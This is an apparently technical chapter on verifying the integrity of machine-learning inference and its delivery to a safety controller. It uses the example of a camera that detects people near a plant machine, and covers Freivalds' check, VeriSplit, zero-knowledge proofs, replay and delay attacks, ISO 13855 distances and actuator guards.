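A designer could protect the integrity of inference on an accelerator by reserving the accelerator for the Secure World, checking its firmware and restricting which memory it can access. This adds the accelerator to the trusted computing base. The designer could instead leave the accelerator untrusted and check its results, which also works when another machine does the arithmetic.

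A gateway, the small computer that connects a site's devices to the network, could run a larger and more accurate person detector than the camera can. As with the camera, a signature alone would not show that the gateway ran the model. Many gateways are Linux boards with DRAM, which exposes them to Rowhammer.

How thorough a check has to be depends on what the other machine might do. A machine that runs a smaller model to save computation will get nearly every number wrong. An attacker who wants a single false "no person" result can run the right model and change only the last number. Some checks almost always catch the smaller model but would rarely catch the single changed number.

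### Checking a layer without repeating it

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying a matrix of weights *W* by a vector of inputs *x*. Freivalds' check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, tests whether a returned vector *y* equals *Wx* without repeating the multiplication. The verifier draws a secret random vector *r* and computes *r*ᵀ*W* once, in advance. For each inference it then checks whether

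*r*ᵀ*y* = (*r*ᵀ*W*)*x*.

Both sides are single numbers. Suppose *W* has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and *x* is (5, 6). The correct result is (16, 39). With *r* = (7, 2), the precomputed vector *r*ᵀ*W* is (20, 15). The left side is 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190, and the right side is 20 × 5 + 15 × 6 = 190. If the worker returns (16, 40), the left side becomes 192 and the check fails.

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, each side takes 256 multiplications, so the check needs 512 instead of 65,536. It also saves memory, since *r* and *r*ᵀ*W* take up 2 KB at four bytes per number, while the layer's 8-bit weights take up 64 KB. A microcontroller could therefore check a model that is too large for it to store, provided a trusted party supplies the precomputed vectors.

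The verifier does this arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Suppose the worker returns *y* + *e*, where at least one entry of the error *e* is not zero modulo *p*. This wrong result passes only if *r*ᵀ*e* = 0. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, only one of the *p* possible values for the entry that multiplies the non-zero error makes the sum zero. A wrong result therefore passes with probability at most 1/*p*. With *p* = 2³¹ − 1, that is about one in two billion, and a second secret vector squares this probability.

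The guarantee is lost if *r* leaks. An attacker who knows that *r* is (7, 2) can add 2 to the first entry and subtract 7 from the second. The result, (18, 32), is wrong, but 7 × 18 + 2 × 32 is still 190. On the camera, *r* would have to stay in the Secure World.

### Whole numbers and activation functions

Models with 8-bit weights and inputs suit this check because their sums are exact. A product of two such numbers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a sum of 256 products lies between about −4.2 million and 4.2 million. That range is much smaller than *p*, so two different valid results never have the same remainder modulo *p*. The verifier must also reject entries outside the range, since a worker could otherwise add *p* to an entry unnoticed.

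Floating-point numbers are harder to check. Each addition rounds the result, so two machines that are working correctly can get slightly different sums if they add the same numbers in a different order. The check then needs a tolerance, and an attacker can hide small changes inside it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a related problem with cryptographic proofs for large language models. Many proof systems work on a whole-number version of the model, whose results drift from those of the floating-point model that customers use. An honest provider may then be unable to prove a genuine answer. The camera's model already uses whole numbers, so the checked model and the deployed one can be identical, as long as both round the same way when they scale sums back to 8 bits.

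Activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, need separate treatment. Freivalds' check works because combining the outputs gives the same number as combining the weights first. That is no longer true once a network replaces negative values with zero. For example, this step turns 5 and −5 into 5 and 0, which add up to 5, but it gives 0 if 5 and −5 are added first.

The verifier therefore checks the matrix multiplication and applies the activation function itself. For 256 outputs this takes a few hundred simple operations, but the verifier needs the results of every layer, not just the final label. An accelerator on the same chip can leave them in memory that the verifier can read. Sending them over the camera's serial link would take almost nine seconds for each 100 KB.

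### Slalom: a trusted processor supervises a fast one

*Slalom* (2018), by Tramer and Boneh, applied this idea to servers with a TEE in the main processor and a faster, untrusted processor such as a GPU. The TEE converts inputs and weights to whole numbers modulo a prime. It sends the linear layers to the untrusted processor, checks each result with Freivalds' method and computes the activation functions itself.

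A second version also hides the input. Before a picture arrives, the TEE draws a random mask *m* for each layer and computes *Wm*. During inference, it sends *x* + *m*, receives *W*(*x* + *m*) and subtracts *Wm*, which leaves *Wx*. Because the mask is uniformly random modulo *p*, the masked input reveals nothing about the picture to the GPU. Each inference needs fresh masks, and preparing them takes as much multiplication as computing the layers. The TEE saves time when the picture arrives, but it has to do this work earlier or get the masks from somebody else.

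On the plant's camera, the Secure World could act as the TEE and the accelerator as the GPU. The picture never leaves the chip, so the version without masks would be enough. The Secure World would have to lock or copy each layer's result before checking it, because malware could otherwise change it between the check and its use.

### VeriSplit: borrowing a computer in the same home

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) begin *VeriSplit* with the example of a home where a cheap camera is too slow to run a large model while a gaming computer nearby is idle. The two devices come from different manufacturers, so the camera's maker may fear that the computer will copy the model, access private pictures, or return answers from a lighter model to save computation. The threat model also includes a computer that deliberately returns wrong results to make a competitor's product look bad.

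VeriSplit has a separate measure for each concern, and the camera's maker chooses which to use. Masks like Slalom's protect the picture. To protect the weights, the camera gives two computers differently masked copies of them, and the masks cancel out when the camera combines the two results. The two computers must not cooperate, because together they could recover the weights.

Because VeriSplit keeps models in floating-point form, its masks cannot be perfectly random. If a mask can be up to *k* times as large as the range of the data, an observer can tell two possible values apart with probability 2/(2*k* + 1). For *k* = 10 this is about 9.5%. Much larger masks reduce accuracy. When both the picture and the weights were masked, accuracy on a large image model dropped once *k* exceeded 10. Masking only one of them had no noticeable effect until *k* reached about 10,000.

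VeriSplit checks integrity by recomputing samples instead of using Freivalds' check. In the version that sends out the whole model at once, the computer hashes the inputs and outputs of every layer, then builds a Merkle tree by repeatedly combining the hashes in pairs until one remains. It sends this final hash with its answer and so commits to every intermediate number without sending them.

Later, when the camera has time, it picks a random part of some layer and requests the numbers from the computer. The computer returns them with the neighbouring hashes, which let the camera confirm that they belong to the original commitment. The camera then repeats that part of the calculation. It also needs to keep the picture or its hash to confirm that the calculation began with the right picture.

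If the results consist of *n* parts, *b* of which are wrong, and the camera checks *a* of them, the forgery escapes with probability

C(*n* − *b*, *a*) / C(*n*, *a*),

where C(*n*, *a*) is the number of ways to choose *a* items from *n*. A lazy worker whose parts are all wrong fails the first check. An attacker who falsifies one part in a hundred escapes a check of one part 99% of the time. For the plant, a single forged answer at the wrong moment could be enough to injure someone.

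Zhang and colleagues report that VeriSplit cut inference time by 28% to 83% compared with running the model on the device. They used a Raspberry Pi 4 with restricted resources as the device and a desktop with a powerful graphics card as the helper. The biggest reduction was for a large image model on a device limited to 1 GB of memory, where local inference took 82 seconds. Local inference was much faster with 2 GB, so part of the reduction came from the device having too little memory for the model.

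These times leave out the later check. For VGG16, an older image classifier, the device needed 1,746 milliseconds on its own and 491 milliseconds with the helper. Checking 1% of the intermediate results over Wi-Fi took another 1,503 milliseconds. A device that waited for the check would need about two seconds, longer than if it had run the model itself. VeriSplit therefore suits a doorbell, which can detect a dishonest helper an hour later, better than a controller that has to decide before the machine moves.

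### CheckNet and other statistical checks

In *CheckNet*, Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung (2019) tried to detect tampering from the answer itself. The first part of their method, HashCheck, uses a small network to predict a 64-bit code from the input and a fixed random projection to compute a similar code from the output. The verifier rejects the answer if the two codes differ in too many bits. For a ten-category image classifier, the check took about 1% as much arithmetic as the inference.

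The second part, CrossCheck, expands the output layer from ten values to, for example, 100. The owner secretly assigns these values to 30 overlapping sets of ten and retrains the last layer so that each set gives the right answer by itself. A worker trying to change the label does not know which values to alter, and an uninformed change makes the sets disagree.

The team measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a forged answer looks more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With MobileNet, a network for mobile devices, the AUC was 0.98 for random answers, 0.95 for targeted changes and 0.88 for replays of an answer to a different picture. CrossCheck cannot detect a replay, because the old answer is internally consistent. The most obvious attack on the plant is to replay a "no person" answer. HashCheck is then the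 only defence, and it relies on a small network's estimate of the larger one's answer. That estimate would probably be least reliable on difficult pictures, such as one with a worker half hidden behind a pallet.

More recent statistical checks verify only a sample of the calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a method in which the worker commits to all intermediate results. The verifier then picks a random output and follows one path back through the layers to the input, checking each step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested such a protocol on Llama-2-7B, a language model far larger than any that runs on a microcontroller. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, verification took 12.44 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 MB. A full cryptographic proof of the same inference took 388.3 seconds to produce.

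The method is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. It assumes that a different model produces clearly different intermediate results everywhere. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that security against a worker that invents an arbitrary set of results is still an open research problem. Song reports a similar limit: with the default settings of FlashProve-Next, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. These guarantees are reasonable for a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, but they offer little protection against an attacker who needs only one wrong bit.

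### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For inference, the statement is that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that anyone can check such a proof without trusting a chip manufacturer. The proof can also hide the weights or the input image.

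The prover, the machine that ran the model, writes the inference as a long list of equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. It then shows that it has intermediate results that satisfy all of them. Proofs of matrix multiplication often use a protocol called sumcheck, which checks a long sum in rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge and the number of remaining terms halves, so a sum of 65,536 terms takes 16 rounds. For activation functions, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in an agreed table, which needs only 256 entries for 8-bit inputs.

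Proving that an inference was done correctly takes far longer than the inference itself. Xia and colleagues explain that the equations may use numbers about 256 bits wide where the model used 8 or 16 bits, and that the prover must commit to all the intermediate results as well as the weights. The verifier does much less work than the prover.

*Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) tested nanoGPT, a small language model with about 250,000 parameters, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The model is close in size to the 211,000-parameter person detector that researchers attacked with bit flips. The paper compared its results with published figures for ezkl, an older proof system. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) tested larger models, including the image classifier ResNet-50, on a server with 4 TB of memory.

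| System | Model | Parameters | Prover's time | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | nanoGPT | 0.25 million | 14 s | 0.52 s |
| ezkl | nanoGPT | 0.25 million | 237 s | 0.34 s |
| ZKTorch | ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 6,270.5 s | 62.8 s |

The ezkl figure excludes more than 400 seconds of one-time preparation. As the ZKTorch row shows, verification can be slow even when the proof is only 85 KB. Other proof systems keep the verifier's work constant. *zQR* (2026), which concerns proofs of other computations, measured verification times of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on Apple phones and computers, regardless of the computation's size.

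Some of the speed comes from changing the model. Jolt Atlas divides the inputs of certain activation functions by four to keep its tables small. This changed outputs by less than 55 units on a 128-unit scale, which Benno and colleagues consider acceptable for most tasks. A shift of that size in the camera's scores could turn "person" into "no person", so the plant would have to test and use the altered model.

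*Bionetta* (2025) aims to generate proofs on a phone. It builds the weights into the equations as constants, so the weights have to be public. Linear layers then add no proving work, and the amount of work depends on the number of activation functions. The proof is 320 bytes for a model of any size. The report counts a system as suitable for phones if it can prove inference by a compact image model on 28 × 28 pictures in under 30 seconds, using under 3 GB of memory. Bionetta meets that standard, but 3 GB is about 12,000 times the working memory of the NUCLEO board.

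A microcontroller could therefore verify a proof but could not realistically produce one. A gateway could produce it, but 14 seconds is too slow for deciding whether a machine may start. The delay would not matter after an accident, when the plant could prove to an insurer that the approved model had answered "no person" at 9:01, without handing over pictures of its workers. The statement being proved has to include the sensor's tag and nonce for that picture, because otherwise the plant could produce a valid proof about a photograph of an empty floor.

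### EVOLVE: proof of execution on a server

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own software, from the server's operator. Ordinary attestation records what the virtual machine contained when it started. Nothing inside the virtual machine separates the model from other code, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the machine's software can replace the model's result. The microcontroller designs do not work with TDX because it cannot isolate one function from the rest of the virtual machine.

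Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this in software. Their system, EVOLVE, modifies the program during compilation so that a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware checks certain memory writes and function calls before they execute. The monitor lets only the requested model's code write the output. EVOLVE uses four bits instead of APEX's single EXEC bit, to record that the model started, that it finished, that there were no forbidden writes and that there were no forbidden calls. The processor's attestation report includes the input, the output and the four bits, and the verifier accepts the output only if all four bits are 1. The team formally verified the functions that make the monitor's decisions, but not the whole monitor.

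Of the two average slowdowns given earlier, 1.07 times is for decision trees, which classify data through a series of yes-or-no questions, and 2.13 times is for small neural networks. The first average understates the slowdown in running the trees themselves. Most took 1.5 to 2.78 times as long to run, but this added only microseconds to requests that also include about 20 microseconds for creating the attestation report. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so networks that write often and calculate little slow down the most, with the worst taking 3.73 times as long. The largest absolute increase was still under two milliseconds, which is negligible for a plant.

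All the test models classified short lists of measurements, and none was a convolutional image model. EVOLVE also needs a program that runs without an ordinary operating system. Its threat model excludes physical attacks, so if the plant's owner is under suspicion, EVOLVE would suit a data centre better than a server at the plant.

### Choosing a check for each machine

| Where the model runs | Suitable method | What the system must accept |
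|---|---|---|
| Accelerator on the device's chip | Freivalds' check in the Secure World | The Secure World handles every layer's result |
| Another device in the same home | VeriSplit | It may discover a false answer too late |
| Server with TDX or a similar TEE | EVOLVE | Trust in the processor's manufacturer, and no GPU |
| Two gateways without trusted hardware | Both run the same model, and the controller compares the answers | Twice the computing, and at least one honest gateway |
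| Gateway whose answers an outsider may question | Zero-knowledge proof after the event | Seconds to hours of proving |

The two-gateway option works best with models that compute in whole numbers, because two uncompromised machines then return identical scores and any difference is suspicious. The gateways should come from different suppliers and have different administrators, or one stolen password could compromise both.

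For the plant, the simplest choice is to keep the person detector on the camera's processor as long as the detector is accurate enough. A signed inference takes about 1.4 seconds there, and the proof covers all the arithmetic. If the plant needs a larger model, an accelerator with Freivalds' check keeps the picture and the evidence on one chip. Moving the model to a gateway adds a second machine to protect and a network link that can fail, and the camera still has to prove where the picture came from.

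## From authentic output to physical action

After the camera signs a "no person" result, the result must reach the controller in time, and the controller must turn it into movement or a stop. An attacker who cannot forge results can interfere with their delivery, or bypass the controller and switch on the motor directly.

### What can happen to a message

| Attack | Example in the plant | How the controller notices |
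|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Malware invents a "no person" answer | The signature or MAC is wrong |
| Wrong device | A camera in an empty storeroom supplies the answer | The key belongs to another camera |
| Replay | An attacker resends last night's answer | The nonce or counter value is old |
| Reordering | An older "no person" arrives after a newer "person" | The counter value is lower than the last one accepted |
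| Delay | A genuine "no person" arrives after somebody has walked in | The time limit has passed |
| Suppression | "Person" never arrives | The time limit passes without an answer |

Reordering can happen without an attacker. *On the Safety Implications of Misordered Events and Commands in IoT Systems* (2021) lists typical delays for home devices of 0.056 seconds to a computer in the same building and 1.4 seconds to the manufacturer's cloud. If the camera sent one answer through the cloud and the next one directly a second later, the older answer would arrive last.

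An attacker can delay an encrypted message without being able to read it. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites earlier work showing that TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections, is not enough to stop such attacks on IoT devices. Commands can be delayed as well as reports, so even if the camera's "person" report arrives on time, the controller's stop command may reach the motor late. The controller can measure delays without sharing a clock with the camera, by counting from the moment it sent the nonce.

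Industrial safety protocols already combine several of these checks. OPC UA is a widely used standard for communication between machines, and the OPC Foundation's *4 Overview of OPC UA Safety* describes a safety layer with a running number, a time limit, device identifiers and a CRC. A table in the foundation's *5.3 Safety measures* shows why the layer needs all four. For example, the running number detects lost and misordered messages, but only the time limit detects late ones. These measures address transmission errors, so the plant also needs a MAC or a signature to detect forgery.

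The controller must also keep track of which numbers it has used, even after a power cut. The OPC Foundation allows it either to store the last number permanently or to restart from a random 32-bit number. The random number is adequate against accidents. But an attacker who had recorded a year of answers, one every 1.5 seconds, would have answers for about 21 million of the 4.3 billion possible numbers. Each restart would have a 0.5% chance of picking one of these, and the attacker could cut the power repeatedly. A stored counter or a much longer nonce avoids this.

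### When no valid answer arrives

A signature can authenticate only the messages that arrive. An attacker can block messages without the signing key by infecting the camera with malware, jamming the radio signal or cutting a cable. The controller cannot distinguish these attacks from a crashed camera or an ordinary network fault, so it has to respond to all of them in the same way.

OPC UA Safety provides fail-safe substitute values, which replace the real values when the safety function enters its safe state. For the camera, the substitute is "person", so the controller should treat a missing, late or invalid answer as "person" and stop the machine.

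### How far a person walks during one inference

The time limit determines how far from the machine the camera has to detect people. The relevant rule is in ISO 13855, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which covers the positioning of safeguards. ISO published the current edition, the third, in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula for the minimum distance:

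*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*_DS + *Z*

*K* is the approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking. *T* is the time from detection until the machine is safe, including its stopping time. *D*_DS is how far part of the body can reach past the safeguard before the safeguard responds, and *Z* covers allowances such as measurement uncertainty.

On VECODI's board, inference and signing together take 1,392 milliseconds. A person walks 2.23 metres in that time, including 0.37 metres during signing. The worst case is longer, because the person may enter just after the camera has taken a picture. The camera then finishes processing that picture, with a correct but outdated result of "no person", before it takes the next one. The table assumes that each message takes 56 milliseconds and that the machine needs 300 milliseconds to stop.

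| Step | Time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Inference and signing for the picture that just missed the person | 1,392 ms | 2.23 m |
| Answer, new request and second answer | 168 ms | 0.27 m |
| Inference and signing for the next picture | 1,392 ms | 2.23 m |
| Stopping the machine | 300 ms | 0.48 m |
| Total | 3,252 ms | 5.20 m |

These 5.2 metres do not include *D*_DS and *Z*. A real calculation would also need longer times, because ISO defines response time as a maximum and VECODI's figures are averages. If the picture arrives over the slow serial link, the two cycles add another 0.85 metres.

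Suppressing answers need not increase the distance much. Suppose each "no person" answer lets the machine run until 3.2 seconds after the controller sent the request. Normally, the next answer arrives about 3.0 seconds after that request and renews the permission. If an attacker blocks it, the machine begins stopping at 3.2 seconds and has stopped by 3.5 seconds, which raises the distance to 5.6 metres. The 3.2 seconds must be counted from the request, because malware could otherwise gain time by delaying a finished answer.

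The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall. The vision-based devices it lists use reference patterns or stereo vision, so the calculation shows the effect of the delay but does not show that a learned person detector would be acceptable. ISO also does not apply these distances to safeguards that only sense presence. The plant could therefore use a pressure mat to stop the machine and the camera only to confirm that the area is empty before a restart, when an extra second matters less.

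### What each stop costs

The camera sends an answer every 1.5 seconds, or 57,600 a day. If the network loses one in 10,000, the machine stops about six times a day. The controller could tolerate one missing answer and stop only after two in a row. If losses are independent, that would happen about once in five years, but the extra cycle would add 2.4 metres to the distance. A better option is for the camera to resend the same signed answer, which takes little more than 0.1 seconds and adds about 0.2 metres. Resending is safe because the controller accepts each counter value only once.

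False alarms would be a bigger problem for the plant than lost messages. If the benchmark model raises a false alarm for 14% of empty pictures, it would signal the machine to stop about every 11 seconds, and staff would soon be tempted to switch the check off. A more accurate model would reduce both the lost production and that temptation. ISO also describes a gentler response, in which a machine changes its speed or path to keep its distance from a person. A slower machine can stop sooner, and a false alarm then disrupts production less.

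Someone who jams the network can still halt the plant for as long as the jamming lasts. Tolerating more missing answers would not solve this, since the jammer can block more answers.

### Making the evidence faster

A shared key would remove nearly all the signing time. *The SA4P Framework* (De Vaere, Stöger and colleagues, 2024) reports creating a short authenticated message in about 40 microseconds on the same type of chip as VECODI's board, with hardware support for the MAC. VECODI's signature takes 230 milliseconds. Over the two cycles in the table, this would shorten the distance from 5.2 to about 4.5 metres. Inference would account for 3.7 metres of that, so a faster model or processor would help more than faster cryptography.

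With ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the camera can do most of the signing computation before the model produces its output. On a single processor core, this only moves the computation to another time. Doing it between two pictures would save 0.37 metres in the worst case, half as much as a shared key would save.

The controller can also stop the machine on an unsigned "person" message, because a false alarm only halts production. The camera would send the message first and its signature afterwards, so the machine would usually stop 0.2 seconds sooner. The plant still could not plan for a shorter safety distance, because malware might withhold the early message.

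The verifier's location matters more than any of these. If the manufacturer's cloud checked the answer and sent the verdict back to the controller, the typical delays in *On the Safety Implications of Misordered Events and Commands in IoT Systems* would add 2.9 seconds, or 4.6 metres. The controller should therefore hold the camera's public key or a shared key and check the answers itself.

### Checking before acting and auditing afterwards

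A check before the machine moves can prevent an injury, but it has to finish within the time limit, so a MAC suits it. A signature is better for an audit, which can take hours but has to convince someone who trusts neither the controller nor the plant's owner.

The camera can supply both. It sends a MAC with every answer and has its Secure World keep a running hash,

*H* ← SHA-256(*H* ‖ *N* ‖ answer),

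where *N* is the nonce. Once a minute it signs *H*. At VECODI's speed this takes 0.4% of the processor's time, and the signature covers about 40 answers. An inspector who has the stored answers can recompute *H* and detect any later change. The camera would need to sign between two inferences, and the controller would have to allow for that occasional delay in its time limit.

The log should also contain the controller's requests. If malware discards every "person" result, a log of only the answers that arrived will show an empty floor, but the unanswered requests will reveal that results are missing. A copy held outside the plant would make it harder for the owner to delete unfavorable records. A log cannot undo an accident, so auditing suits reversible decisions, such as issuing a bill or ordering maintenance, better than starting a machine.

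### Guarding the actuator

Checking the model's output does little good if malware can switch on the motor directly. This is especially a risk when the same chip runs both the code that checks the output and the code that drives the motor's relay.

SA4P, the framework by De Vaere and colleagues, puts a small trusted component called a Peripheral Guard between a device's software and its sensors and actuators. The guard blocks all access by default. To use the motor, the software first asks the guard for a challenge, which contains a counter value, the type of access and a MAC. The software forwards this to a trusted computer called the deployment manager. If the MAC is valid, the counter has risen and the manager's policy allows the access, the manager returns an authenticated grant. The guard opens access for a period *T*_auth, provided the grant arrives within a time *T*_chal of the challenge.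 Access therefore ends no later than

*T*_chal + *T*_auth

after the manager sends the grant. De Vaere and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that verifies protocols, to prove that the steps happen in the required order. Tamarin does not model elapsed time, so they derived the time limits from that order by hand.

In the plant, the controller could act as the manager and send a grant only after a valid "no person" result. The guard would be in the motor's drive. The prototype uses 20 milliseconds for *T*_chal and 10 seconds for *T*_auth. These values may suit the homes, offices and hotel rooms it was designed for, but a person could walk 16 metres in 10 seconds. With *T*_auth at 1.6 seconds, access would end about 3.1 seconds after the original request, within the 3.2-second limit.

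In a test with a separate guard chip, a request and grant took 6.16 milliseconds on average, in which time a person walks one centimetre. Network and serial links accounted for 5.79 milliseconds of that. The guard can also run in the Secure World of an existing chip, where it needs 6.62 KB of storage and 1.9 KB of working memory. A hardware timer ends the access, and the Normal World cannot block that timer's interrupt.

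The chip's flash is rated for at least 10,000 writes, so storing a new counter value every 1.5 seconds could wear it out in about four hours. SA4P therefore updates one number in flash only at each restart and counts individual requests in working memory, so the two numbers together never repeat.

A moving machine requires two changes to the usual arrangement. First, the guard must require permission only for running and let the machine stop without it. De Vaere and colleagues argue that an actuation the guard prevents causes no harm, but blocking a stop command can. Second, the motor's run signal should end when *T*_auth ends. De Vaere and colleagues also suggest placing a latch, a circuit that remembers the last command, behind the guard so that software needs permission only to change it, but a latch set to "run" would keep the machine moving after the permission expired.

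*End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) protects a whole chain of devices. Only one driver can access each output device, and only one protected program, which authenticates every input, can access that driver. Every physical output therefore results from genuine physical inputs, processed as the program's source code specifies. If the motor starts, some sensor must have reported the conditions for starting it. However, an attacker can still suppress messages, so the motor may keep running when a person is in front of the camera.

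Even authorised commands can conflict, for example when a production schedule starts the machine just as the camera detects a person. RemedIoT, a system by Liu, finds alternative actions for around 80% of such conflicts between devices. A safety controller needs a simpler rule, under which a stop always overrides a start.

### Results that depend on earlier results

If the camera reports "no person" only after three empty pictures in a row, it has to store a count, which SLAPP protects with a hash in the Secure World. *SLAPP*, the later version of Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes's paper, calls this a proof of stateful execution.

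The proven function must call the Secure World twice. The first call compares the stored data with the saved hash, and the second saves a new hash after the function changes the data. The Secure World accepts the new hash only if the comparison succeeded and a proven run is in progress. The two calls added 22 bytes to the function.

To save space in the Secure World, the paper also suggests storing a MAC of the data in the Normal World instead of a hash in the Secure World, and describes this as equally secure. But a MAC alone would allow a replay. Malware could save the count "two" with its valid MAC and restore both later, after the camera had seen a person and reset the count. To prevent this, the MAC would also have to cover a counter stored in the Secure World.

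### Pooling results from many devices

Sometimes no single result matters much, but a server combines results from many devices. The camera's supplier might want to improve its model with data from 500 plants without collecting pictures of their workers. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the new weights. The server combines them as

*W* ← *W* + η × Σ(*O*ᵢ − *W*)/*m*,

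where *W* is the shared model, *O*ᵢ the weights from device *i*, *m* the number of devices and η a step size. A single compromised device can shift the shared model by any amount ηδ if it sends *W* + *m*δ. Limiting the size of each contribution would reduce the damage, but smaller forgeries would remain. Sending forged contributions of this kind is known as poisoning.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes prevent it with a chain of proofs. The first proves that the device started with an empty data set. Each reading then needs its own proof that the intended function took it from the sensor and added it to the data. The last proves that the intended training function used this data set. Because the Secure World checks the saved hash at every step, malware cannot add or alter readings between steps.

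In a test, the NUCLEO board trained a small network on 120 hourly readings to predict electricity use. This took about 3.1 seconds, or 3.8 seconds including the proof. A desktop computer checked the proofs from 500 devices and combined their models in less than a second.

In the other experiment, a smart meter reported electricity use under local differential privacy, so the device added random noise to each reading before sending it. The device first encodes the reading as a list of bits with a single 1. Each bit then becomes 1 with probability *f*/2, becomes 0 with probability *f*/2 and otherwise stays the same. The device stores this noisy list and reuses it whenever the same reading recurs, adding a second layer of noise to each report. The server can estimate how common each reading is across many homes, but the reports reveal little about any one home. The noise also makes poisoning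 harder to spot, because a genuine report may look just as odd as a forged one.

Producing a proven report took about 0.68 seconds, 1% more than in a version that ran everything in the Secure World. That version also had to produce proofs, so the comparison leaves out most of the time they add. Reading the meter and adding the noise took 9 milliseconds, and hashing took nearly all the rest, as in the SLAPP test described earlier. With one reading every three minutes, this uses only 0.4% of the processor's time.

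Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes simulated four attacks on the meter and two on the training. The attacks altered the code, the stored data or the final result, and the proofs exposed all six. Their claim to separate forged from genuine data without error applies only to malware. Against physical manipulation, they suggest also combining the results with a method that limits the influence of outliers, such as a kind of median.

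Suppression is also a problem here, and it is harder to handle than at the machine. Suppose 500 cameras each report once an hour whether anyone came too close, and 10% of the true answers are "yes". If malware on 100 cameras withholds every "yes", the server receives about 40 of them among 490 reports, and so calculates a rate of 8.2%, which is wrong even though every report has a valid proof. The server cannot count missing reports as "yes", because ordinary network faults would then inflate the figure. It can calculate bounds on the true figure, here 8% if all ten missing reports were "no" and 10% if all were "yes".

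## Deriving integrity requirements for a critical system

No plant can put every available protection on one small camera. Signatures take time, secure memory is scarce, and full control-flow attestation would delay the camera's output enough to create a new danger. Safety engineers decide which protections are necessary by starting from the harm and working backwards to the components.

In the plant, the harm is an injury. The hazard, the state that can lead to that harm, is the machine running while a person is near. The camera contributes to this hazard when the controller accepts a "no person" result while somebody is there.

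### From the hazard to a miss rate

A risk assessment determines how often a safety function may fail. Machine builders express the result as a performance level from a to e. According to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), robots that share their workspace with people commonly need level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

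Suppose the plant's machine needs the same level, and its builder counts every missed person as a dangerous failure. This is a simplification, since such figures mainly describe hardware breakdowns. If people walk up to the running machine twice an hour, the camera must miss no more than one in two million of them, while the benchmark model might miss one in seven.

Testing could hardly confirm such a low rate. After *n* independent trials without a miss, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so the plant would need six million such trials. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar figure for self-driving cars, which would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

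The camera can be less reliable if a pressure mat stops the running machine and the camera only confirms before each restart that nobody is standing beyond the mat. If the machine restarts ten times a day and somebody is still in the area at one restart in a thousand, the camera has to detect a person once every 100 days, or 2,400 hours. It can then be allowed to miss about one person in 400, and 1,250 staged restarts without a miss would support that figure. The mat now has to meet the strict limit, but it is a simple device that fails in well-known ways. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) likewise lets engineers set a lower requirement for a learned component when conventional components provide redundancy.

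### Every path to a false "no person"

The miss rate covers only the model's own errors. To find other causes of a wrong answer, the engineer traces the answer back from the controller to the scene and asks at each step what could make it false. The engineer then writes a testable requirement for each cause.

| Path | Requirement | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: a counterfeit sensor, an old recording or a radio signal supplies the picture | Every picture comes from the installed sensor, with approved settings, after the controller's request | Sensor tag with nonce; covered-pixel alarm | Attempts to swap the sensor and replay pictures; interference test on the installed cable |
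| Model: it overlooks a person | At most one miss in 400 people present at a restart | Training on pictures from the hall | Staged restarts with varied people, clothing and lighting; separate tests with adversarial patterns |
| Model: somebody installs an altered or outdated version | Only the current combination of firmware, model and decision rule runs | Signed updates, version counters, model hash | Attestation of the installed camera; failed attempts to load an old version |
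| Model: a stored weight changes | No altered weight stays in use for more than about a minute | Error-correcting flash, rehashing | Fault-injection tests |
| Execution: malware skips or disturbs the inference | Each answer comes from one complete run | Proof of execution | A valid token for each answer; analysis of the design, including DMA |
| Execution: malformed data hijack the driver | No input can cause a write outside the picture buffer | Fixed transfer length, guarded memory | Code review; tests with malformed pictures |
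| Output: somebody forges, replays or swaps the answer | The controller accepts only this camera's answer to its latest request | One key per camera, nonce | Tests with recorded answers and a second camera |
| Timing: a true answer arrives too late | No restart happens more than 3.2 seconds after the request | Timer in the controller | Longest measured response times under load |
| Failure response: no valid answer arrives | The controller assumes "person" | Fail-safe default | Tests with a cut cable and a crashed camera |
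| Bypass: malware starts the motor directly | The motor cannot start without current permission | Guard in the motor's drive | Attempts to start the motor from compromised software |

An attacker needs only one of these paths, so a strong mechanism in one row cannot make up for a weak one in another. An engineer who started from the camera's output would overlook the bypass, because it involves no false answer.

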